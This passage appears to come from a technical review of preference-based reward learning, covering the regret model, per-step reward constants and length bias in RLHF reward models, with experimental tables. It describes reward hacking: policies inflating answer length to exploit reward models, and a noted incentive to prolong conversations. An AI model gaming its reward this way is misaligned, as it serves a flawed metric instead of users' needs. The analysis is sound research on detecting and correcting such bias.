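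In a variable-horizon task, adding a constant to the reward at each step can reverse the optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues give the example of a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Shifting the reward to +1 per step makes it best to avoid the goal forever, and the preference comparisons cannot rule out this shifted reward. The theoretical paper *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also notes that pairwise preferences identify a reward only up to an additive constant, and therefore avoids working directly with the reward.

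In practice, the training procedure sets the offset. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero because the comparisons did not determine their position. Other teams have limited the network's output to a fixed range or penalised large weights. Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods do not discuss the methods' assumptions about the task. An average of zero is harmless if the task never ends, but it can remove the incentive to finish a task that does, as Naik and colleagues warn about reward centering.

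Knox and colleagues tested the problem on human data. They taught people recruited online a delivery game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1 for fuel, or −2 on brick roads. Reaching the destination gives +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and both end the episode. The participants then compared pairs of three-move segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

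The first round of data contained 1,437 of these comparisons, and both segments in each pair had the same number of moves before the end of the episode. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward to these data, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy by the game's true reward, with random moves set at 0 and the best possible policy at 1. With the partial-return model, the policy scored −12.7. The van probably kept driving and paying for fuel, because the penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep applies only once and could hardly produce such a low score.

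### A fixed point for the scale

As a stopgap, Knox and colleagues set the reward in the absorbing state to zero and added segments in which the episode ends before the third move, with dummy moves in the absorbing state filling the remaining places. If one segment has one real move and the other has three, the constant adds c to the first and 3c to the second. It no longer cancels, so people's choices contain information about the fuel cost.

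The full set of human data, which included these comparisons, led to a nearly optimal policy. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought the score back down to −12.7. The other comparisons from the second round remained, so having less data does not alone explain the failure. In 100 randomly generated gridworlds with simulated preferences, the partial-return model also did worse without early endings.

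Knox and colleagues call the method imperfect. It assumes that people attach no value to the time after an episode, which the comparisons don't establish. If finishing a delivery freed the van to make another, people might prefer to finish early for that reason, and the learned reward would give the wrong penalty for each move. Kostrikov and colleagues use the discriminator to estimate the value of the absorbing state, whereas Knox and colleagues fix that value at zero and learn the other rewards relative to it from the data.

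### Judging segments by regret

Their more basic reply is to change the assumption about what people are judging. In the regret model, people prefer the segment that departs less from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)],

where V* is the return that the best policy would collect from that state onwards. The chance that someone prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ is then logistic(regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁).

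In the gridworld with −1 per step, a segment of two moves towards the goal and a segment of two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If the agent starts 5 steps from the goal, V*(start) is −5. After two moves towards the goal, V*(end) is −3 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two moves away, V*(end) is −7 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives the segment that moves towards the goal a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

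Under this model, the constant can be inferred from preferences because V* depends on it. If every step were worth +1, entering the goal would give up all later reward and so have high regret, while wandering would have none. A consistent preference for reaching the goal would then be evidence against that reward. Knox and colleagues prove the general result for unlimited comparisons that cover every pair of segments. Segments that follow an optimal policy have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal actions in each state can be read from the top-ranked segments.

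The regret model scored 0.999 on the first round of delivery data, where the partial-return model had scored −12.7. It also predicted the human choices somewhat better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. When Knox and colleagues fitted a weight for each part of the formula to the data, the value of the end state had almost as much weight as the rewards in the segment, but the value of the start state had only about half as much. People's judgments were therefore closer to regret than to partial return, but did not match it exactly.

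Once the data included early endings, the regret model's advantage was much smaller. With 3,000 simulated comparisons per gridworld, each labelled by the model that would learn from it, the regret model found a nearly optimal policy in 96 of the 100 gridworlds and the partial-return model in 91. Regret is also harder to compute, because V* changes whenever the candidate reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated it with a stored set of policies, which is feasible in a small grid but would be difficult in a large task. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour.

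### Mistaking regret for reward

Many systems learn rewards by assuming that human preferences reflect partial return. These systems often work well, even though the preferences may really reflect regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Such a system approximately learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of single-step regret. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it equals the true reward plus the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues had shown to be safe.

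A learned approximation might give the best action in a state 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero, because adding a constant does not change its fit to equal-length comparisons. An agent that treats these values as rewards does best by circling forever if some loop has a positive total, and by ending the episode if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which a constant cannot affect. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small gridworlds. In 73 of those, two facts together correctly predicted which method did better: the sign of the best loop's total and whether the right policy was to end the episode. Adding transitions from the absorbing state moved the best action's score closer to zero but did not remove the bias.

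*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) restates that regret and partial return predict the same preferences when the two segments start in the same state, end in terminal states and have predictable transitions. Two complete answers to one prompt are whole episodes that meet this condition when a language model is described token by token. They also usually differ in length, so a constant added to each token's reward would not cancel when the answers are compared.

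Knox and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that developers treat each answer as a separate episode, even for chatbots that hold multi-turn conversations. If a developer instead added up the scores over a whole conversation, the reward model's arbitrary constant would become an offset per turn. A positive offset would reward the model for keeping the user talking, and a negative one would reward it for ending the conversation.

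## Evidence that preference-trained models exploit length

Language models have tended to write more after preference training since the early experiments with the method. Singhal and colleagues cite reports of this from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation and from WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions using web searches. They say earlier work had largely dismissed the growth in length as an artefact of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. In a paper first released in 2023 and published in 2024, they measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from length. They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time to find what caused the growth.

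### Longer outputs in three settings

The comparisons come from three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled pairs of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of model-written chatbot replies.

For each collection, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then ran PPO on a version of Meta's small open model Llama-7B that had already been trained on example answers. On new prompts, mean answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

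Length limits probably reduced these figures. The limit at test time was 256 tokens, and a typical Stack answer reached it. On WebGPT the limit during training was 156 tokens, yet the trained model averaged 230 when allowed 256. It had apparently learned to delay the end-of-sequence token well beyond the training limit.

Replacing PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced the growth in output length but did not remove it. Mean lengths after DPO were 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

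### How much of the gain in reward came from length

Average reward can rise because answers of a given length get better, or because the model shifts to longer answers that already scored higher. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of these differences:

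NRG = Σ (n_b / N) · (reward after training in bucket b − reward before training in bucket b),

where n_b is the number of responses in bucket b, counting both models, and N is the total number.

Suppose short responses score 0 and long ones score 1. A model writes 80 short and 20 long responses, for an average score of 0.2. After training, it writes 20 short and 80 long responses, and each kind scores 0.1 higher, which raises the average to 0.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 gain, or 14 per cent, is non-length reward gain.

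On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 in total but by only 0.02 within length buckets, a share of 2.0 per cent. The within-bucket share was 27.2 per cent on RLCD and 53.4 per cent on Stack. Stack's share may be higher because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow. Technical answers may also have more features besides length that a reward model can score.

On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths changed so much during training that few buckets contained enough responses from both before and after. The researchers repeated the measurement with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT lengths much closer to the starting point. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1 per cent on WebGPT, 56.5 per cent on Stack and 19.1 per cent on RLCD, so most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came from the shift to longer answers. However, the method also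 attributes to length any improvement that comes with it, such as when a longer answer scores higher because it covers another useful point.

### Training on length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula:

R*(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

The target length L was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. With a target of 156, a response of 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The formula ignores both the question and what the response says. As a simpler baseline, the researchers drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest.

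The table gives mean length in tokens, followed by the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight responses | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

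The length-only reward, a formula that counts tokens, came within two percentage points of the learned reward on every dataset. With 500 prompts per dataset, differences this small are within sampling error, so reward models fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons had no measurable advantage on this test.

Length alone can't explain why the model trained on a length-only reward wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time, while that model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. RLCD shows the same pattern. Removing the KL penalty made answers on both datasets longer, but they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the reference model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

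All these win rates come from simulated annotators built on three OpenAI language models, including an early GPT-4. The researchers warned that these annotators might have a length bias of their own. Picking the longest of eight responses barely improved the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD, so the annotators didn't always favour length, but on Stack it did about as well as PPO. The measured lengths and rewards are therefore firmer evidence than the win rates.

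### Changing the optimiser

If PPO caused the growth, changing PPO ought to stop it. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes:

- tripling the KL penalty, to hold the policy closer to the starting model
- rescaling rewards by their running mean and standard deviation
- adding (1 − length/N)·σ to the reward, which turns into a penalty above N tokens (σ is the running standard deviation of the reward)
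- leaving responses above a length threshold out of the training batches

The next table gives the results of these changes and of three changes to the reward model's training data. It again shows mean length, but the percentages are now win rates against standard PPO, so 50 per cent means equally good.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
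| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long responses left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Data balanced by length | none reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Data filtered by confidence | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

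Most of the changes to PPO shortened the outputs, some greatly. But the responses were always longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than under standard PPO. In the runs marked "failed", the reward did not rise during training. These results are what we would expect if longer responses were the policy's main way to earn more reward.

A further check used a harmlessness reward model trained on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. PPO with this reward did not make outputs longer, whereas it did in the experiments where the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

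### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong bias

Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer response was preferred in the preference data, and compared this with the behaviour of the reward models. In the data, longer responses were preferred only slightly more often than shorter ones.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
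| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Each correlation is the average of the correlations within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts do not inflate it.

A slight imbalance in the preference data towards longer answers is compatible with a high correlation between reward scores and length, because correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, even if the scores hardly vary. A reward model that has learned little besides length will give scores that vary mostly with length. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the annotators only about 6 percentage points more often than a rule of always choosing the longer answer.

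Optimisation then magnifies the imbalance. Suppose a reward model compared two responses only by which was longer, and predicted that the longer one wins 55.7 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its reward for the longer response would be higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy would then produce the longer of two otherwise equally likely responses about 300 times as often as the shorter, though real training stops far short of this.

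To see how the reward models picked up the pattern, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data. From the second pass on, they recorded how much higher the preferred response in each pair scored than the rejected one. Most of these margins stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. The preferred response was usually longer in pairs with a large positive margin and shorter in pairs with a large negative one, so the reward models' most confident errors usually favored the longer response. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples has an outsized effect on training. A larger reward model, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was only slightly more accurate.

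### Changing the data

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from balancing the data by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs from each group until the longer response was preferred in half of them.

On Stack, this changed the correlation of reward with length from 0.55 to −0.09. With the optimiser unchanged, PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and they beat those of standard PPO 57 per cent of the time. The use of a language model as judge is unlikely to explain this result, because a bias towards length would have worked against it. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but part of that drop is to be expected if the test pairs still favoured longer answers.

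Balancing was less successful elsewhere. On WebGPT, it left a reward model with 52.6 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model must have learned to prefer length from something other than how often longer responses won overall.

A second change to the data added pairs that ranked a losing answer to the right question above a winning answer to a different question. Accuracy held steady or improved, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. But Stack answers stayed at the length limit, and RLCD answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. A lower correlation does not guarantee shorter outputs, partly because it does not measure how much reward each extra token brings. The third change removed about half of the training pairs based on the reward model's confidence. It also lowered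 the correlations, but it made the reward models less accurate, and no policy trained this way beat standard PPO.

### Where the preference for length comes from

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people may favour long answers because complex answers are hard to check and length looks like thoroughness. But length bias can also arise without human raters. RLCD had the largest length imbalance of the three datasets, although a model wrote all its responses and the instructions given to the model determined which one was preferred. A model told to be unhelpful probably tends to write less.

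The imbalance can also be hard to notice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the preferred responses in its data were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not separate them from the rejected ones. WebGPT's data could be described the same way, yet its reward model followed length closely.

Public voting sites now provide far more human judgments, on newer models. On Compar:IA, a French government site, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on 116 models. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers, formatting and language, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length advantage was associated with 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning. This would raise a 50 per cent chance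 of winning to 52 per cent.

The association was much stronger among short answers. The same increase in length went with 44.6 per cent higher odds of winning below the median length, enough to turn an even contest into a 59 per cent chance of winning, but only 6.3 per cent higher odds above it. A reward model that learned one constant value per token from such votes would therefore overvalue extra length in answers that were already long. The votes are observational, and Zilinskas and colleagues note that longer answers may win because they are more complete. They also adjusted for a measure of vocabulary that automatically falls as text gets longer, so the estimate for length depends partly on how the statistical model separates the effects of the two measures.

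*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another voting experiment, found a larger raw advantage for longer answers. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and conference attendees and online visitors compared the assistants without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72 per cent of 999 decisive votes. It won 57 per cent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

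Some of that advantage came from differences between the assistants, since the three with the lowest ratings often gave very short answers. After adjusting for the assistants and for formatting, Huang and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero in the first round of voting. In a second round, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length was associated with about 48 per cent higher odds of winning, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero. List items were associated with more wins in both rounds.

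### Recent reward models on school mathematics

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some may have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three were from the recent Skywork family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model from 2023 built on the DeBERTa network. One of the Skywork models was leading RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

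Llama-3.1-8B attempted each problem 100 times, and one correct and one incorrect solution were kept, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long with the same answer, averaging 477 words. The test was whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length doesn't affect the scores, the concise and verbose versions should beat the incorrect solution equally often. The table gives the percentage of the time each version did. "Nulled" means a correction that removes information about length from the reward model.

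| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, nulled | Verbose, nulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The older model did no better than chance with concise solutions and much better with verbose ones. All four newer models did worse with verbose solutions. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, so it often gave a concise wrong answer a higher score than a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

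Length bias may not explain the entire drop. A small model that expands a solution to nearly three times its length can introduce mistakes or empty repetition, which a reward model should score lower. The test also covers only mathematics, where extra explanation adds nothing to a correct answer, so it can't show how length affects the same models' scores for advice or essays.

### Removing the length direction

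The correction works on the reward model's internal representation of a response. Before a reward model outputs a score, it encodes the text as a long list of numbers, a vector h. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction p that separates verbose from concise solutions. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along p:

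h_null = h − (p·h)p.

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and the final layer can no longer use the first number. The method doesn't require retraining, and the same subtraction can remove a bias for or against length.

Nulling closed most of the gap for three of the newer models. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. For DeBERTa, nulling reduced accuracy on verbose solutions from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, which suggests that the model had relied on length and could hardly recognise correct mathematics.

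A single direction held most of the information about length. Before the researchers removed it, a simple classifier could tell verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly in the four newer models. Afterwards, the classifier did only a little better than chance in most of them, although the smallest Skywork model kept more of the information. Removing the direction had little effect on general ability, with average accuracy on RewardBench2 falling from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

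### Length bias depends on the comparison

The newer models tended to favour shorter answers on school mathematics, but on RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of prompt, all five models tended to give longer responses higher scores. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and calculated the correlation between length and score within each set. The prompts came from GSM8K and AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions for chatbots.

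| Reward model | RewardBench2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The first column is a rank correlation and the others are ordinary correlations, so their exact sizes aren't comparable. Still, a reward model's scores can have a clear positive correlation with length across a benchmark and almost none among answers to one question. Some questions call for long answers, and if all the answers to those questions get high scores, the overall correlation rises.

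Only reward differences between responses to the same prompt can change what the optimal policy writes. Within prompts, length and reward are much less correlated in the newer models than in the reward models of 2023, whose correlations were between 0.55 and 0.72. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two sets of figures come from different prompts and policies. Three of the four newer models still scored longer answers somewhat higher on AlpacaEval, and even a weak length bias can matter when a policy trains against it for a long time.

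The difference between the correlation across all prompts and the correlation within prompts also matters for checking whether a correction has worked. Fein and colleagues tested a published calibration method that estimates the overall relation between length and reward and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.116. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation within prompts changed sign on AlpacaEval for three of the four newer models and grew on GSM8K for all four. Nulling did better within prompts, with an average size of 0.04 on AlpacaEval, after the researchers recomputed the direction from AlpacaEval responses.

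Other recent measurements also find a weaker bias than in 2023. In *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, a reward model chose among five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were on average 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones. The model chose the longest candidate for 30.8 per cent of the prompts, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right.

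More training may reduce length bias in some domains but not in others. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at increasing scale, compared results with and without an adjustment for style and found that length was the main style factor. In some domains, the gap between the adjusted and unadjusted results stayed the same or shrank as training grew, which the paper interprets as a sign that scale gradually overcomes length bias. In subjective domains, the gap widened.

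### Policies trained on recent preferences

Reward models are only one stage of the pipeline, so their scores don't show how much a finished model will write. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalised fine-tuning with real and simulated users and found that it made responses about a third longer in the paper's baseline type of conversation.

Results were more varied in the second stage of *RSI Arena*. Huang and colleagues gave each of the ten agents three more days to train its assistant, along with the votes on that assistant and the answers people had compared. They did not tell the agents that longer answers had tended to win. Nine agents used DPO or a similar method, and most combined it with other training.

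Five of the ten assistants wrote longer answers after training. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens to 508, and its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below, even after adjustment for length and formatting. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra went from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model. A third assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length. The agents chose their own data and methods, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the votes. But it shows that training on human preferences need not make answers longer, even when the voters usually chose the longer one.

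## When a reward for length amounts to a bonus per token

The difference in timing between a survival bonus, paid at every step, and a language model's single score at the end matters less than it might seem. Suppose the score has the form

R(y) = q(y) + b·n,

where q(y) is the quality of response y, n is its length in tokens, and b is the length slope, the change in reward per additional token with quality held fixed. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes a sum of this kind when it corrects reward models for length bias. With a positive b, the model has the same incentive to continue as an agent with a survival bonus of b per step, as long as there is no discounting, the model chooses its own length, and training finds the extra reward. All of this is roughly true of preference training. The weakest part of the comparison is the constant b, since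 real reward models don't value every extra token equally.

### One payment or many

For a response of n tokens, a reward of b·n at the end gives the same undiscounted return as a reward of b for each token. The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. If a partial response of k tokens has a potential of b·k, every token before the last earns an extra b. The last token loses b(n − 1), because the potential drops to zero in the absorbing state, so its reward becomes b·n − b(n − 1) = b. The two reward schemes therefore differ only by a potential-based reward, which never changes the optimal policies.

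Some training methods use this fact to give a model earlier feedback. *RED* (2024) divides a reward model's score for a whole response among its tokens, and argues that this speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) similarly spreads reward over the turns of a conversation while keeping each conversation's total the same. *RREDCoT* (2026), which spreads a reward over segments of a model's reasoning, states the general condition that the redistributed rewards must add up to the original return. The timing of the rewards can still affect how fast a model learns.

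A reward of b·n on the last of n tokens is equivalent to a bonus of b on every token only if there is no discounting. At γ = 0.99, the final reward is worth b·n·γ^(n−1), which peaks at about 37b near 100 tokens and then falls, so a model would have a reason to stop. The per-token bonus is worth b(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ), which keeps rising towards 100b, so it would give the model no reason to stop. Preference training normally has no discounting, so the two rewards encourage length equally.

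### How far a constant slope stretches an answer

In the gridworld, the agent began to delay as soon as the reward for each step was positive. In a language model, the bonus per token also has to overcome the KL penalty, under which the optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β).

Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.01 at every token, so that its answers average 100 tokens, and suppose all answers are equally good. The optimal policy then writes an answer of n tokens with a probability proportional to

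0.99^(n−1)·e^(bn/β).

Each additional token multiplies this by 0.99·e^(b/β). The optimal policy therefore also stops at a constant rate, 1 − 0.99·e^(b/β), and its mean length is 1 divided by that rate. If b/β is 0.005, the rate falls to about 0.00504 and the mean rises to 198.5 tokens. The last column of the table gives the policy's KL divergence from the reference model in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

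| b/β | Chance of stopping at each token | Mean length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.0149 | 67 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0090 | 111 | 0.006 |
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | 198.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.009 | 0.0010 | 953 | 6.3 |
| 0.010 | 0.00005 | 19,867 | 193 |
| above 0.01005 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The threshold in the last row is the point where the reward for one more token equals its KL penalty. A policy that never stops assigns probability 1 to continuing, where the reference model assigns 0.99, so its penalty is β·log(1/0.99), or about 0.01005β, per token. If b is larger than that, every extra token adds more reward than penalty, and only the maximum response length keeps the answer finite. The KL penalty thus acts like a small negative reward at each step, and a length slope that exceeds it acts like a survival bonus in a task with a time limit.

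Only the ratio of b to β matters here, so the scale of the reward model's scores affects length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by it. Doubling all the scores would not change how any two answers rank, but in the example it could move b/β from 0.005 to 0.010 and the mean length from about 200 tokens to nearly 20,000. In a classical task without a KL penalty, doubling every reward does not change the optimal policy.

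The table also suggests why training would lengthen answers before it exploited other flaws in a reward model. Doubling the length of the answers takes only 0.30 nats, because the model needs only to be slightly less likely to stop at each opportunity and doesn't have to write improbable text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a search algorithm to look for strings of tokens that a reward model would score highly. The best string was so improbable under a Llama chat model that writing it 1 per cent of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

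Responses still grow this much in recent training runs. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, rising steadily throughout training.

### Estimating the slope from comparisons

A slight imbalance in a reward model's training data can give it a slope well above the threshold. The longer answer won 55.7 per cent of the WebGPT comparisons, so a reward model that learned only length would score the longer answer about 0.229 higher. If the two answers in every pair differed by 50 tokens, the slope b would be 0.229/50, or about 0.0046. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, b/β would be about 0.114, more than eleven times the threshold. If answers were limited to 256 tokens,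 the optimal policy in the example would reach the limit about 92 per cent of the time.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the real slope, because the gaps between the WebGPT answers varied and the reward model learned at least a little besides length. But the choice of 50 tokens hardly matters, because the gap would have to be about 570 tokens to bring b/β below the threshold, and the answers in that dataset average 169 tokens.

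The calculation is possible only because the answers in a pair have different lengths. In the delivery game, the per-step constant cancelled because the segments were equally long. For two complete responses, the formula is

P(y₁ preferred) = logistic(q(y₁) − q(y₂) + b(n₁ − n₂)),

and the last term stays unless the lengths are equal. Take two equally good answers of 150 and 100 tokens. The longer one should win 55.7 per cent of the time if b is 0.0046 and 44.3 per cent if b is −0.0046. With enough comparisons, the data settle both the sign and the size of the slope. The constant in the classical problem is arbitrary, whereas a reward model's length slope reflects a pattern in its training data.

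Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people compare fragments of behaviour of every length, including empty ones, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. If people compare only complete episodes, their choices don't determine the rewards for steps that can never occur, and they can't reveal a potential-based addition with the same potential in every starting state. A per-step constant is not such an addition when episodes can end, so comparisons of complete episodes of different lengths can reveal it. The proofs assume unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The paper leaves open what happens when the fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

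Even unlimited comparisons would determine only the total score R, not how it divides into quality and length. If longer answers win because they cover more, a length-only fit wrongly attributes that advantage to b instead of q. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero. The policy responds to the total either way, but the division matters to a developer who wants to remove the bias without also removing a real preference for detail.

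### Why the growth stopped

In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT answers grew from 100 tokens to 230 and then stopped growing. Stack came closer to the example. The researchers had doubled its length limit from the usual 128 tokens to 256, but its answers were still at the limit after training, and the paper describes them as tending to be "unboundedly long."

Tripling the KL penalty is a sharper test. With b at 0.0046 and β at 0.12, b/β would still be nearly four times the threshold, so a fully optimised policy should still have produced answers that ran to the limit. The actual answers averaged 120 tokens, so either the slope was not constant at that size or the policy was not fully optimised.

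Training may have ended before the policy came close to the optimum. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting a policy's KL divergence from its reference model also limits its average reward, provided the reference model's rewards are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Lengths in the example meet this condition. A policy that averages 230 tokens is only 0.47 nats from the reference model, so a run that stops early can easily end there even if the optimum has no limit.

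But lack of training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps, with 64 responses in each, and runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement in reward. The KL divergence also usually fell in the second half of training, which is hard to reconcile with a policy still moving toward ever longer answers.

The length limit during training probably had a large effect. It was 156 tokens on WebGPT, so the policy could not earn reward for any token after that. If the policy in the example learned to reach token 156 every time and then stopped at the reference model's rate of 0.01 per token, its answers would average about 219 tokens under the test-time limit of 256, not far from the observed 230. The agreement is partly luck, because real answers don't end at a constant rate.

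The reward for length may also flatten out. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve that was nearly linear up to about 100 tokens and then level or slightly falling. If b applied only to the first 100 tokens in the example, the mean could not exceed 199, however large b was, because after those tokens the policy would have no reason to stop later than the reference model. With b/β at 0.114, the mean would be about 190. A curved reward like this can still be given token by token, but the amount depends on how much the model has already written, so it is not strictly a per-step offset.

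Growth also depends on how much the reference model's answers vary in length. Most models end an answer when it seems complete, so the lengths of different answers to one question may cluster around a typical value. If they follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts the mean by

(variance of length) × b/β,

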